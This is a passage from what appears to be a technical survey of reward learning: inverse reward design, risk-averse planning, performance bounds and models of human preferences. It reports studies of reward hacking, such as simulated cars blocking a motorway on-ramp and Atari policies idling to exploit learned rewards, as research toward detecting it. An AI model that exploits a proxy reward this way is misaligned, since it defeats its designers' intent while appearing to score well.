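Alice first writes a reward that counts only the price, and the assistant picks flight C. She adds a $5 penalty for each stop, the assistant picks flight A, and she thinks she has finished. But any overnight penalty below $6 would also have made A the best flight, and so would a bonus for flying overnight. Inverse reward design can't narrow down the value Alice puts on flying overnight, because it learns only which behaviour was best in training.

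The assistant can learn more by offering Alice two deliberately poor reward functions that both ignore stops. One counts only the price and picks C, and the other adds a $3 overnight penalty and picks B. Alice prefers B. Since both flights have one stop and B costs $2 more, her overnight penalty must be more than $2. The assistant now knows her penalty is between $2 and $6.

Small questions also make the normalising constant easy to compute, since it covers only the options on offer. To choose a question, the machine estimates how much the answer would tell it:

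expected information = H(answer) − average H(answer | true reward)

H is entropy, a measure of unpredictability. The first term favours questions whose answers the machine can't predict, and the second removes those that Alice would answer almost at random. Mindermann and colleagues also tried questions in which the machine fixes most of the weights and asks her to set one or a few of the others, for example with a slider.

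They tested the method on lists of 100 flights with 20 features each, and in a grid of 100 squares with 20 hot or cold objects to approach or avoid. Simulated designers answered 20 questions about one training environment, and the machine then planned for the mean reward in 100 new environments. After as few as five answers, even small, randomly chosen questions led to better plans than ordinary inverse reward design. Choosing questions by how informative they were helped further, and the machine often identified the true reward exactly.

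These conditions were favourable because the simulated designers followed the softmax rule with β = 0.5, the value the machine assumed, and the true reward was always on the machine's list of candidates. In one test without the second condition, the true reward depended on interactions between features but the machine considered only simple weighted sums, and it became confident but still planned badly. When its candidates included the interactions, it could learn them even from questions about simple weighted sums.

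But answering questions about one training environment doesn't solve the problem of the pot of gold. Mindermann and colleagues point out that the machine can't learn the weight of a feature absent from that environment. If Alice's maps contain no lava, none of the reward functions she compares will lead the robot into it, so her answers won't depend on how she feels about lava. To learn that, the machine needs to ask about different environments.

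### Asking about new environments

In *Assisted Robust Reward Design* (He and Dragan, 2021), the robot proposes the environments itself. The designer writes a reward that works in a few environments, and the robot searches a large collection for the environment where another reward from her would be most informative. These tend to be edge cases, where the current reward is likely to fail. She then revises the reward, and the process repeats. He and Dragan tested this in a simplified driving task where a car must merge into the leftmost lane past other vehicles and obstacles. With simulated designers, the car's behaviour in new environments improved faster than under the alternatives. The search can't find problems that don't arise in the collection, so the car may still face unexpected problems on the road.

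Designers may also find it easier to consider one environment at a time. Ratner, Hadfield-Menell and Dragan (2018), in *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer*, asked people to write a separate reward for each environment and then used inverse reward design to combine them. Across a grid world and a robot-arm task, this took 51 per cent less time on average than writing a single reward for all the environments, and regret in new environments was 70 per cent lower. The researchers had shown participants the behaviour to aim for, so the study tests how well people can write a reward for a known goal.

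In *Risk-averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (Liampas, 2023), a robot groups the environments it encounters into batches. It chooses one question for each batch, and the designer answers it separately for each environment. Until the robot is sure of the reward, it plans cautiously, either for the worst of a set of sampled rewards or for the average minus a penalty for variance.

Liampas tested this in grids of 144 squares, again with simulated answers. When the robot asked about only one environment, its plans were close to the best possible after about 50 answers, but it never fully identified the true reward. With batches of five environments, it fully identified the reward after 15 or 30 answers, depending on how many questions it asked about each batch. With batches of ten, it needed only one question, which required ten answers.

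In another test, each of six batches introduced features that had been absent from the earlier ones. The robot still reached the best possible performance after about 40 answers, even though, at ten answers per batch, the last new features would have appeared only after 50. This was probably because the robot was choosing from a fixed list of complete reward functions. Once it had used the familiar features to identify one function on the list, it also had the weights for features it had never seen. A person's feelings about grass don't reveal her feelings about lava in this way, so the test probably overstates how quickly a robot could learn about features that are really new.

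While the robot was still uncertain about the reward, the cautious plans had less variable rewards than plans for the mean, but they earned much less true reward. Some robots stayed near the start and ignored their goal, a problem Liampas calls "blindness to success". The cautious plans earned as much as the others only when the robot was almost sure of the reward and no longer needed caution. Liampas adds that a robot with a very large penalty for variance might even choose a harmful action because it was certain of the consequences.

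### Uses in 2025 and 2026

Researchers have rarely tested inverse reward design outside small worlds like these. Recent work on faulty rewards uses larger simulators, but it generally uses only part of the idea and omits the posterior.

Inverse reward design assumes that the proxy produces nearly ideal behaviour in the environment it was written for. Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025) argue in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* that this assumption fails in the problems they study. In their traffic simulator, a proxy that rewards average speed leads self-driving cars to block a motorway's on-ramp so that no one else can merge. A machine that made the assumption would infer that the designer wanted the ramp blocked.

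Their method starts from the written reward and learns a correction to add to it. The designer compares the machine's behaviour under the current reward with that of a separate reference policy. When her preference contradicts the written reward, the method mainly lowers the reward for the behaviour she rejected, on the assumption that most faulty rewards overvalue some behaviour. In simulators of traffic, pandemic policy and insulin treatment, and in a small grid world, again with simulated preferences, it matched or beat every alternative they tried for the same number of comparisons. The method produces a single corrected reward function, so the machine has no measure of its remaining uncertainty about the intended reward.

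Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026) give a newer answer to the reference-point problem in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*. They also plan for the worst plausible reward, but first rescale every candidate reward to have the same average and spread under a reference policy. This removes the arbitrary zero point, provided the designer has a sensible reference policy.

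Language models now write reward functions for robots from a description of the task. This code is a guess at what someone meant and may be wrong in situations the description didn't mention, so it could be treated as evidence of the intended reward. Current systems mostly try to find the best code instead. *RDA* (2026) defines the problem as finding the one reward function that scores highest against an instruction. *Chain of Uncertain Rewards with Large Language Models for Reinforcement Learning* (Mo, 2026) measures uncertainty about pieces of code, rather than about the intended reward, to help the system decide what to reuse. *Uncertainty-aware Reward Design Process* (2025) likewise uses uncertainty to make the search more efficient. A robot trained on the resulting reward function would have no more reason to avoid lava than Alice's robot that takes its reward literally.

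The closest parallel for language models is so far only an analogy. *Cheap Reward Hacking Detection* (2026) treats a user's prompt as a proxy for the user's intention, which also includes requirements the user never stated and alternatives they had already rejected. Applying inverse reward design to prompts would require a model of which situations the user had in mind when writing them. Alice's robot had this information because it knew her training maps, but a language model would usually have to guess.

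## Simulations that guard against the worst plausible reward

In Lavaland, planning for the worst sampled reward kept the robot out of the lava, but some of Liampas's cautious robots never left the start. A machine can plan less cautiously by judging each plan under a chosen share of the worst plausible rewards, rather than only the very worst one.

Suppose the posterior contains five equally likely reward functions, and the machine must choose between two plans:

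| | Reward 1 | Reward 2 | Reward 3 | Reward 4 | Reward 5 | Mean | Average of the worst 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plan A | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | −20 | 4 | −5 |
| Plan B | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

The value at risk at level α is the highest return that a plan reaches or exceeds with probability at least α. For plan A at α = 0.6, it is 10, since the plan returns 10 with probability 0.8. At any level above 0.8, it drops to −20. If the fifth return were −2,000 instead of −20, the value at risk at α = 0.6 would still be 10.

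The conditional value at risk is the average return over the worst 1 − α of cases. At α = 0.6, it averages the returns under the worst two of the five rewards, so plan A scores (−20 + 10) / 2 = −5. If the fifth return were −2,000 instead of −20, the score would be −995. Conditional value at risk is therefore better suited to problems with rare disasters.

Each number in the table is already an average over the chance events that could occur while the machine carries out the plan. The remaining risk is epistemic, since it comes only from not knowing which reward is the true one.

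### A bound on how far a policy falls short

Brown and Niekum (2017), in *Efficient Probabilistic Performance Bounds for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of a hospital robot that has learned from demonstrations how to lift a patient out of bed. Before using it, the hospital would want to know how much worse the robot's policy might be than the best one. Nobody can calculate this directly without the true reward, but it is possible to calculate it for any reward R in the posterior:

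loss(R) = value of the best policy under R − value of the robot's policy under R

Brown and Niekum sample many rewards from the posterior, calculate the loss under each and sort the losses from smallest to largest. Because high losses are bad, the value at risk is near the high end of the list. With 1,000 samples, the 950th smallest loss estimates the loss that the robot would exceed under only 5 per cent of plausible rewards. Another 1,000 samples would give a slightly different estimate, so they allow for sampling error by choosing a loss further up the list. For 95 per cent confidence, their formula gives the 961st smallest loss, or the 99th if there are only 100 samples.

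Drawing more samples reduces the sampling error, but it doesn't make the posterior more accurate. The formula also treats the samples as independent, but successive samples from a method like PolicyWalk resemble one another, so the margin should probably be somewhat wider.

The size of the loss depends on the scale of the reward, which behaviour alone doesn't determine. Brown and Niekum assume that the reward is a weighted sum of known features, and they fix the scale by making the absolute values of the weights add up to 1. The hospital would still have to decide whether a loss of 0.1 on this scale was acceptable.

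Brown and Niekum compare this with a bound for the worst possible reward. Suppose the robot spends two more discounted steps on grass than the demonstrator does, and differs less on every other feature. The most damaging reward puts all its weight on grass, so the worst-case bound is 2, even if the demonstrations make such a reward very unlikely. They report that their own bound was tighter and more accurate in a grid world and a driving simulator, and that it needs far fewer demonstrations than earlier high-confidence bounds.

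### Where to ask for another demonstration

If the bound is too high, the robot can ask for another demonstration. *Risk-Aware Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Brown, Cui and Niekum, 2019) uses the same calculation to decide where to ask. Its method, ActiveVaR, finds the best policy for the most probable reward, then calculates the value at risk of that policy's loss for each possible starting state. The robot asks what to do in the state with the highest value at risk, updates its posterior and repeats the process until the highest value at risk falls below a chosen threshold.

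Other methods ask about the squares where the robot is most uncertain about the right action, but that uncertainty may not matter much. In one small grid, every route from the right-hand edge crosses a blue square. ActiveVaR and a method based on uncertainty both began by asking what to do in the bottom right-hand square. The uncertainty-based method then asked about another square next to a blue one, although the robot couldn't have avoided blue from there, while ActiveVaR asked about a square next to a yellow one. In larger grids, with 64 squares and 48 features, ActiveVaR's questions reduced the loss faster than random questions or the uncertainty-based method's questions.

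ActiveVaR can also show the person a short run of its own behaviour and ask which parts were good. Another method, ARC, learned more from each question of this kind. But ActiveVaR chose a question in 0.01 seconds, while ARC took 866 seconds, which is too long to expect a person to wait between questions.

Concentrating on loss is a disadvantage if the environment may change. Before the council rerouted the park path, mistaking one of the commuter's two candidate rewards for the other would have caused no loss, so ActiveVaR would have had no basis for querying which was right.

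### Balancing the average against the worst cases

A bound can reveal that a policy is risky, but the machine still has to find a better one. Brown, Niekum and Petrik (2020), in *Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning*, propose a method, BROIL, that searches for the policy with the highest value of

λ × mean + (1 − λ) × conditional value at risk

where λ is between 0 and 1. Plan A scores 4λ − 5(1 − λ), or 9λ − 5, and plan B always scores 3. Plan A therefore wins only if λ is greater than 8/9. Even a machine that gave the mean 85 per cent of the weight would choose plan B.

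The designer chooses λ to suit the task. Brown and colleagues contrast a car that detects an unfamiliar object in the road with a robot vacuum that detects an unfamiliar pattern on the floor. The car should probably slow down or change lanes, while carrying on is less risky for the vacuum. Setting λ to 0 can be a mistake even for a car, because it might then never join a busy motorway.

To find the best policy, BROIL needs a definition of conditional value at risk that works with a finite set of samples. The obvious one, the average of all returns at or below the value at risk, fails for plan A. The value at risk is 10 and all five returns are at or below it, so the average is 4 instead of −5. BROIL uses this formula instead:

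conditional value at risk = max over σ of [σ − (average shortfall below σ) / (1 − α)]

For plan A, the best σ is 10. The fifth return falls 30 short of it and the others don't fall short, so the average shortfall is 6 and the result is 10 − 6/0.4 = −5.

The return under each sampled reward is a weighted sum of how often the policy takes each action in each state, so the search is a linear program, which computers can solve efficiently. Finding the policy with the best ordinary value at risk is NP-hard, so no known method can do it efficiently in general. The linear program requires a finite number of states and actions and known transition probabilities. *Policy Gradient Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning* (2021) removes these requirements by improving the policy in small steps instead.

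BROIL can also mix plans. Suppose plan C returns −20 under reward 4 and 10 under the others. A and C then both score −20 over the worst 20 per cent of cases. Choosing between them by coin toss gives an expected return of −5 under reward 4, −5 under reward 5 and 10 under the others, which raises that score to −5 and keeps the mean at 4. This protects the person's average over many days, but if reward 5 is the true one, she still gets −20 on about half of them.

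A second version of BROIL measures each return relative to the demonstrator's, which provides the reference point that worst-case planning lacked in Lavaland. Suppose the demonstrator's own behaviour, which the machine can't copy exactly, would return 10 under the first four rewards and 3 under the fifth. Plan B then looks less safe because it falls short by 7 in four cases out of five, and plan A scores higher once λ exceeds 9/11 instead of 8/9.

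Brown and colleagues report that BROIL achieved better average and worst-case returns than earlier methods. But the benefit depends on the posterior. In the grid worlds of Bajgar and colleagues, planning for the worst tenth of rewards gained little with the two accurate posteriors, ValueWalk's and QVIRL's. With the overconfident AVRIL posterior, it raised the true return from −22 to 37, on a scale where a random policy scores 0. Using a better posterior helped far more. It isn't clear why planning for the worst tenth helped so much with AVRIL.

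Their results also show that a cautious machine would have rejected the plan the person would most have wanted. The best policy for the true reward scored −4 over the worst tenth of ValueWalk's posterior, compared with 60 for the policy planned for the mean. The expert had visited at most 25 of the 64 squares, and the best policy was not chosen to avoid squares where the posterior was uncertain.

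### Replacing planning with preferences

Each sample in ordinary Bayesian inference requires the machine to work out how to act well under a new reward. For an Atari video game, that takes more than ten hours of training on a graphics processor. At that rate, 100,000 samples would take over a century.

*Safe Imitation Learning via Fast Bayesian Reward Inference from Preferences* (Brown, Coleman and colleagues, 2020) introduces Bayesian Reward Extrapolation, or Bayesian REX, which learns from demonstrations that someone has ranked from worst to best. The Bradley–Terry rule gives the probability of each preference from the total rewards of the two demonstrations, so the machine doesn't have to work out the best policy to infer the reward.

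It would still be slow to run a large neural network on every frame for every candidate reward. Bayesian REX therefore trains the network once, before the inference begins, to summarise the screen as 64 numbers. The training tasks include predicting which action came between two frames, predicting what happens next and reconstructing the image, as well as predicting the preferences. The network then stays fixed, and the reward is a weighted sum of its outputs:

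R(s) = w · φ(s)

Here φ(s) is the list of 64 features and w is the list of weights in the network's last layer. The total reward of a demonstration is w · Φ, where Φ is the sum of its features over all frames. The machine calculates Φ once for each demonstration. With 12 demonstrations, testing a new w then takes 12 × 64 = 768 multiplications, plus evaluating the preference formula. Brown and colleagues drew 100,000 samples in about five minutes on a laptop.

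Evaluating a policy is just as quick. The machine plays the game 100 times with that policy, averages the summed features and multiplies the result by each sampled w to get a predicted return. It uses the 5th percentile of these returns as a lower bound on the policy's performance.

Ranked demonstrations need to be varied. In grids of 36 squares with 20 demonstrations each, Bayesian REX learned about as well from ranked random behaviour (average loss 0.006) as ordinary Bayesian inference did from optimal behaviour (0.009). With only two ranked demonstrations, its loss was 1.78, compared with 0.04 for the ordinary method, because two demonstrations provide only one comparison.

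### Whether the bounds exposed reward hacking

Brown and colleagues tested Bayesian REX on five Atari games, using 12 mediocre demonstrations of each. They hid the score from the machine but used it to rank the demonstrations. Policies trained on the learned rewards beat the best demonstration in every game. In Breakout, where the player bounces a ball to knock out bricks, the best demonstration scored 32 and the learned policies scored about 390.

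They then tested whether the lower bound could expose reward hacking. In many games, a player who scores more also survives longer, so a learned reward may increase with survival time. A policy that does nothing can exploit this if doing nothing keeps the player alive. This policy scored zero in all five games. The table compares it with the most fully trained of four policies that had learned from the real score.

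| Game | Doing nothing: predicted mean | Doing nothing: lower bound | Trained policy: predicted mean | Trained policy: lower bound | Trained policy: true score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | 102.5 | −1,557.1 | 57.6 | 31.5 | 2,587 |
| Breakout | 41.2 | 1.0 | 13.9 | 6.2 | 41 |
| Seaquest | 2,471.6 | 842.5 | 55.8 | 25.3 | 888 |
| Enduro | 245.9 | −31.7 | 526.2 | 192.9 | 200 |
| Space Invaders | 18.8 | 3.8 | 150.5 | 63.8 | 598 |

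The clearest success was in Beam Rider, a shooting game. Doing nothing scored best on the mean, but its score varied so much across the sampled rewards that its lower bound was far below zero. In Breakout, doing nothing also had a lower bound below that of the trained policy, but above that of the least trained of the four. In Enduro and Space Invaders, the mean was enough to show that doing nothing was bad.

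The bound failed in Seaquest. The predicted mean works out to about 0.025 per step for both the do-nothing policy and the trained one, so the learned reward grew with the length of the episode. The do-nothing policy lasted 99,994 steps and the trained one about 2,300. Nearly all the sampled rewards had the same flaw, so it could not be detected from their spread. After Brown and colleagues added one ranked demonstration of doing nothing, the lower bound for the do-nothing policy fell to −578.

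Breakout also produced a false alarm. A policy trained on the most probable reward scored 401, almost ten times as much as the trained policy in the table, but its lower bound was −370. This was probably because none of the demonstrations had reached the top rows of bricks, so the posterior allowed that hitting them might be bad. Anyone choosing by the bound would have rejected the best policy. Adding one ranked game from this policy and one from the do-nothing policy raised its bound to 289.

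A different problem appeared when they compared the first 2,000 steps of three Beam Rider policies. One used the trick of moving left and right between the enemies' lines of fire, and the bound correctly ranked it last. But the bound ranked a policy trained with Bayesian REX above one trained on the real score (38.1 against 19.5), although their true scores were 649 and 2,135. Optimising a learned reward tends to produce behaviour that the reward overvalues, and here even the lower bound was too high.

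The bound seems useful for deciding which behaviour to show a person next, but it is less reliable as a test that a policy must pass before use. An ensemble of separately trained networks and dropout, an approximation that takes less compute, also gave mixed results.

### What size of problem is within reach

Bayesian REX handles images, but its posterior covers only 64 weights and includes no uncertainty about the features themselves. It also needs someone to rank the demonstrations. Variational methods try to learn from unranked demonstrations.

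Chan and van der Schaar introduced AVRIL, the first such method, in 2021. One network estimates the mean and spread of the reward in each state, and another gives a single estimate of the action values. A penalty keeps the two roughly consistent. Bajgar and colleagues, who developed the competing method QVIRL, say the results depend heavily on the size of this penalty. In a grid of nine squares, a setting of 0.1 barely changed the posterior from the prior, while 0.5 left little uncertainty about the reward in eight squares.

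QVIRL, published in August 2026, represents uncertainty in the action values. For each state and action, a network produces a mean, a spread and a set of numbers that determine how strongly the value correlates with others. The correlations matter because choices reveal only differences between values, so it may be possible to infer that one action is two points better than another but not how good either is. Like ValueWalk, QVIRL then derives the rewards from the action values.

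Bajgar and colleagues tested QVIRL on two Atari games, Pong and Space Invaders. Each input was four greyscale images of 84 by 84 pixels, and QVIRL learned from 20 unranked demonstrations per game. It scored 19.7 in Pong and 701 in Space Invaders, close to the 20.0 and 740 of IQ-Learn, a strong method that has no posterior. It was also much better than IQ-Learn at predicting the probabilities of the expert's actions in games it hadn't seen.

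As of August 2026, Bayesian inference could handle simple video games with a small set of possible actions. It is less clear whether the posterior is accurate at that scale. It could be compared with the true posterior only in small grids, and the Atari tests measured game scores and predictions of actions, not whether the intervals contained the true reward. The Atari prior also included hand-chosen settings for each game.

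The uncertainty at least helped QVIRL choose demonstrations in Lunar Lander, where eight numbers describe the spacecraft's state. QVIRL started with one demonstration and chose where to request further short ones. It learned much faster when it chose by ActiveVaR or by expected information gain about the reward than when it chose at random.

### What the bounds take for granted

The simulated people in these experiments mostly behaved as the machine assumed. Bajgar and colleagues' experts usually had the value of β that QVIRL assumed, and the rankings in the Atari tests came from the true score. The results therefore can't show how often such bounds would hold for people who make systematic mistakes.

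When Bajgar and colleagues gave QVIRL the wrong β in grid worlds, the effect depended on the amount of data. With few demonstrations, QVIRL did best when β was set below the expert's true rationality. In general, slightly underestimating her rationality was safer than overestimating it.

The true reward must also be among the candidates. If none of the 64 features in Bayesian REX represents something the person cares about, no sampled reward can penalise a policy for ignoring it. Brown and colleagues say their bounds are safe only if the features are good, the sampler has explored the posterior properly and the preferences are accurate. They leave detecting a missing feature to future work.

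A false behavioural model can make a bound too low, as with the driver who wrongly believes that the short road is closed. The machine plans to take the long road, which loses 2 if she cares only about time and nothing if she also cares about the school. After one long trip, the probability that she cares only about time is 0.14, so the 95 per cent value at risk is 2 and the machine asks for another demonstration. After two trips, the probability is 0.03, the value at risk is 0 and the machine stops asking, although the true loss is 2 on every trip. Conditional value at risk, the average loss over the worst 5 per cent of cases, would only delay the error, since it is about 1.0 after two trips and 0.2 after three.

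## Experiments that infer goals from real people

Most of the simulated people described so far made only the errors that a researcher had programmed. Experiments with real people, whose errors nobody programmed, can show whether a behavioural model describes how real people behave. Researchers can't observe a person's true reward, so they have to check the inferred reward indirectly. Some tell participants what to aim for, and sometimes pay them for achieving it. Others ask outside judges what a person seemed to want, or test how well the inferred reward predicts later choices.

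### False beliefs and temptation

The softmax rule treats every mistake as random. Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, also allow for two systematic causes of error: false beliefs and inconsistency over time. Their machine infers a person's preferences, beliefs, impatience and randomness together. It assumes that a reward d steps away is worth 1/(1 + kd) of its full value, where k measures impatience. Under this rule, called hyperbolic discounting, people can abandon their plans.

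Suppose k = 1, and Alice values a doughnut at 10 and a meal at a vegetarian café at 16. When she sets out, the doughnut shop is three steps away and the café five, so the doughnut is worth 2.5 to her and the meal 2.7, and she heads for the café. Two steps later the doughnut is worth 5 and the meal 4, so she stops for a doughnut. Evans and colleagues call her naive because she didn't foresee that she would change her mind. A "sophisticated" person with the same preferences would take a longer route that avoids the shop.

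Researchers tested the model by asking people to interpret the movements of invented characters on a map. In the first experiment, 120 participants had evidence that the character liked the café. They rated giving in to temptation as the best explanation of the naive route, and avoiding temptation as the best explanation of the detour. In the second, participants had no such evidence and wrote their own explanations, 31 for the naive route and 40 for the detour. They mentioned temptation less often than simple preferences and false beliefs, such as the character heading for a noodle shop without knowing it was closed. The model ranked the same three kinds of explanation highest.

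In the third experiment, 50 participants saw a character choose the doughnut chain twice and the café once, taking the detour to reach the café. The model gave a probability of 0.59 that the character preferred the café, and 54 per cent of participants agreed. A second model, which did not allow for inconsistency over time, inferred that the character preferred the doughnut chain. The result only weakly supports the first model, because the reported margin of error was 7 points either way and participants may have been evenly split.

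The characters were invented, so there was no fact about what they wanted. The experiments test whether the machine infers the same goals from behaviour as people do, which is useful only if people infer one another's goals accurately. Evans and colleagues list finding a better standard than human judgement as a priority.

### Using β to detect a missing goal

A robot could also look for signs that none of its candidate rewards is right. Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*, do this by inferring the rationality coefficient instead of fixing it. If x is the path a person demonstrates and θ is a list of weights on the features the robot knows about, then

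P(θ, β | x) ∝ P(x | θ, β) × P(θ, β)

The first term on the right is the softmax rule applied to whole paths. Choices reveal only the product of β and the scale of the reward, so Bobu and colleagues fix the length of θ at 1 to make the values of β comparable.

A high β makes the person's path very probable if some candidate θ explains it well, and improbable if none does. When none does, the best explanation is that she is choosing at random. At β = 0 her path is no evidence about θ, so the robot keeps its prior. A low fitted β is therefore a sign that the candidates may all be wrong, and it also stops the robot from drawing the wrong conclusion about θ.

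Suppose a robot arm can carry a cup along three paths. The robot considers two goals, keeping the cup close to the table and keeping it away from a laptop.

| Path | Score for the table goal | Score for the laptop goal |
|---|---|---|
| X | 1 | 0 |
| Y | 0 | 1 |
| Z | 0.3 | 0 |

The person wants the cup kept away from her body, a goal that isn't on the robot's list, so she demonstrates path Z. One robot fixes β at 3, while another starts with even odds on β = 0 and β = 3. Both start with even odds on the two listed goals.

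| Demonstrations | Probability of the table goal, β fixed | Probability of the table goal, β inferred | Probability that β = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One along Z | 0.70 | 0.54 | 0.82 |
| Five along Z | 0.98 | 0.50 | 0.998 |
| Five along X | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.02 |

With β fixed, the robot becomes almost certain of a goal she doesn't have, because path Z happens to be slightly better for the table than for the laptop. The second robot concludes that none of its candidate goals explains her behaviour. When she demonstrates path X, which one of those goals explains, it learns nearly as much as the first robot.

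How the robot should respond to a low β depends on the task. Bobu and colleagues suggest that it could stop and ask for clarification when working with someone, or ignore the input and carry on when working alone.

They tried the method with 12 people who guided a real robot arm as it carried a cup from a shelf to a table, past a laptop. When participants were told to protect the laptop, a goal on the robot's list of candidates, 10 of the 12 demonstrations led the robot to the right goal with a high β. The other two came too close to the laptop, and pooling all 12 reduced the most probable β from 100 to about 1, though the robot still identified the goal. When participants were told to keep the cup away from their bodies, a goal not on the list, the robot gave similar probabilities to all its candidates and a low β to each.

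### Learning from a push

Often people don't demonstrate a whole task but push the robot when it does something wrong. The robot then has to respond at once, and calculating the full posterior over θ and β takes too long. Bobu and colleagues use a shortcut based on effort. The robot works out how the push changed the features it knows about, then finds the gentlest push that would have changed them by the same amount:

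estimated β = k / (2λ × (effort of the actual push − effort of the gentlest push))

Effort here is the squared size of the push, k is the number of directions in which the person can push, and λ is the weight she is assumed to put on saving effort. If she wants the cup lower and presses straight down, her push is close to the gentlest that would lower it that far, so β is high. If she twists the cup upright and it happens to sink a little, β is low because her push was a very inefficient way to lower it.

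In a calibration study, another 12 people each corrected a feature that the researchers had named, so the researchers knew which pushes the robot should be able to explain. The estimated β was significantly higher for those pushes. The robot uses these data to turn β into the probability that it can explain a new push, and scales its usual update to the reward estimate by that probability.

A third group of 12 corrected the robot while it was learning. In two tasks it carried the cup too high, and in two it held the cup at the wrong angle. In one task of each pair, the robot's list of features left out the one that needed correcting. In those tasks, the robot that estimated β ended up closer to the desired movement than one that trusted every push (p = 0.001), but there was no significant difference when the feature was on the list. Participants also reported less unintended learning from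 the robot that estimated β, but they didn't find it significantly better at completing the task or understanding what they wanted. This makes sense because the robot doesn't learn the missing goal by ignoring a push it can't explain.

Bobu and colleagues showed participants the movement to teach so the researchers could measure success. The study therefore tests how well a robot interprets people with an assigned goal, in simple tasks with few features.

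### When a wrong reward fits well

The warning works only when every candidate goal fits the demonstration badly, and a wrong one sometimes fits well. When Bobu and colleagues changed the person's starting position, some paths that kept the cup away from her body also avoided the laptop. From one of these paths, the robot inferred with a high β that she was protecting the laptop. Other participants took a short path that ignored the laptop, which produced a low β. Varied demonstrations can therefore expose a false explanation, but a robot needs more of them when it has more candidates, because some candidate will fit almost any single demonstration.

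The method would also fail to detect the driver who wrongly thinks the short road is closed. The hypothesis that she cares about the school fits her trips best when β is very large, so the method would assign high confidence to the wrong goal.

False alarms are also possible. Bobu and colleagues' table feature summed the cup's distance from the table along the path, so the best path dropped straight down and then moved sideways. Most people lowered the cup gradually, which looked like poor planning. The robot could not confidently identify their goal from a single demonstration, though it could from all 12. In general, a low β may mean that the true reward is missing or that the behavioural model is wrong, and the method can't distinguish between the two.

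### Summed reward or regret

When people compare two short clips of behaviour, most methods assume that they prefer the clip with the higher total reward. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, propose that people instead judge how good the decisions were. Their measure is regret, the amount of future reward that the agent's choices threw away. When actions have certain outcomes, it is

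regret = V(start) − (rewards during the clip + V(end))

V is the total reward available from a state if the agent acts as well as possible from then on. The probability of preferring a clip follows the softmax rule and falls as the clip's regret rises.

Suppose a delivery van is five steps from its destination and loses a point per step. In the first clip it takes two steps towards the destination, and in the second it takes two steps away. Both clips have a total reward of −2, so a model based on total reward predicts that people are equally likely to prefer either one. The best total reward the van can still get is −5 at the start of both clips, −3 at the end of the first and −7 at the end of the second. The regrets are therefore 0 and 4, and the regret model predicts that people will prefer the first clip with probability 0.98.

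Comparisons based on total reward can also miss changes to the reward that alter the van's best behavior. If we add 2 to the reward for every step, the van gains a point per step and does best by never arriving. But the difference in total reward between two clips of equal length stays the same, so no number of these comparisons could reveal the change. Comparisons based on regret could reveal it, because the van's best actions are now different. Knox and colleagues prove that unlimited comparisons based on regret always identify a reward function with the right optimal policies, including when the discount factor is unknown, and that comparisons based on total reward sometimes can't.

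The theorem doesn't show which model describes people, so Knox and colleagues recruited participants through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, and asked them to compare clips from a delivery game. Reaching the destination earned 50 points, hitting a sheep lost 50, and each step carried a small penalty that depended on the road surface. The regret model predicted the participants' preferences better, and the rewards learned with it produced policies that scored higher in the game.

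Actions in the game had deterministic outcomes, so the participants' answers don't show how people judge decisions whose outcomes depend on luck. For example, buying a winning lottery ticket was probably a bad decision, even though the outcome was good. Knox and colleagues suspect that people can judge either the outcome or the decision, depending on their training and how the question is worded. The regret model also assumes that people can recognise good decisions, which is less plausible when they know little about the task.

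*Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) considers a machine that assumes people judge by total reward when they actually judge by regret. The machine then learns the optimal advantage, the amount by which each action falls short of the best one. This is the true reward plus potential shaping, with V as the potential. So if the machine learns the advantage exactly, the mistake doesn't change the best behaviour in the original environment. It could still mislead the machine in a new environment, as the shaped reward did after the council rerouted the commuter's path.

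### People who teach and people who simply act

In *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, Milli and Dragan (2019) ask whether a robot should assume that people behave differently when they know it is learning from them. In one of their examples, a robot needs to know whether it may walk on the grass. If the grass is allowed, a person who is just walking is equally likely to use the grass or the pavement, while one who is teaching always uses the grass. Suppose the robot starts with even odds that the grass is allowed, and the person takes the pavement. A robot that assumes the person is just walking lowers the probability that the grass is allowed to 1/3, while one that assumes the person is teaching lowers it to zero, which is too low if the person was just walking.

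Milli and Dragan prove that a robot that expects ordinary behaviour but observes a teacher does at least as well as a robot that expects a teacher but observes an ordinary person. The robot that expects ordinary behaviour does at least as well with a teacher as with an ordinary person, because the teacher chooses actions to help that robot. With an ordinary person, it does at least as well as any other robot, because its assumption is correct.

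They then used data that Mark Ho and colleagues had collected from 60 people on Mechanical Turk. Participants moved through a grid towards a goal worth 10 points, crossing tiles of three colours. Each colour was either safe or deducted 2 points, so there were eight possible reward functions. Everyone earned two cents per point. One group earned points only for their own moves, while the teaching group also earned whatever a learner scored after watching them. The teaching group was more likely to visit several safe colours and to loop over safe tiles.

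The robots had to infer which colours were safe. As the theorem predicts, the robot that expected teaching did worse with ordinary participants than the literal robot did with participants who were trying to teach. More surprisingly, it also did slightly worse than the literal robot with the participants who were teaching, though that difference was not significant. It had done better than the literal robot with simulated teachers, so the problem was the model of how people teach, even though the model's settings had been chosen to match these participants.

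Differences between people explain part of the result. Only 70 per cent of the teaching group fit the teaching model better than the literal model. When Milli and Dragan simulated a population with that mixture, the robot that expected teaching became about ten percentage points less accurate, falling to 90 per cent, while the literal robot's accuracy hardly changed. That drop is too small to account for the result with real people, who must also have departed from the model in ways that nobody identified. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac's block-building robot relies on the same kind of assumption, so it could have similar trouble with real partners.

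Giving the robot a more accurate model of the participants' actions didn't help either. Milli and Dragan show how this can happen in an example with two goals and three behaviours. Under both of their models, the first behaviour occurs only with goal 1 and the third only with goal 2, so only the second is ambiguous. One model gives the nine observed behaviours four times the probability that the other does, mainly because it is right about how common the third behaviour is, but this has no effect on the inference. The other model is better at interpreting the ambiguous behaviour, and it gives the nine correct goals a joint probability of 0.15 instead of 0.13.

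### Learning people's biases from data

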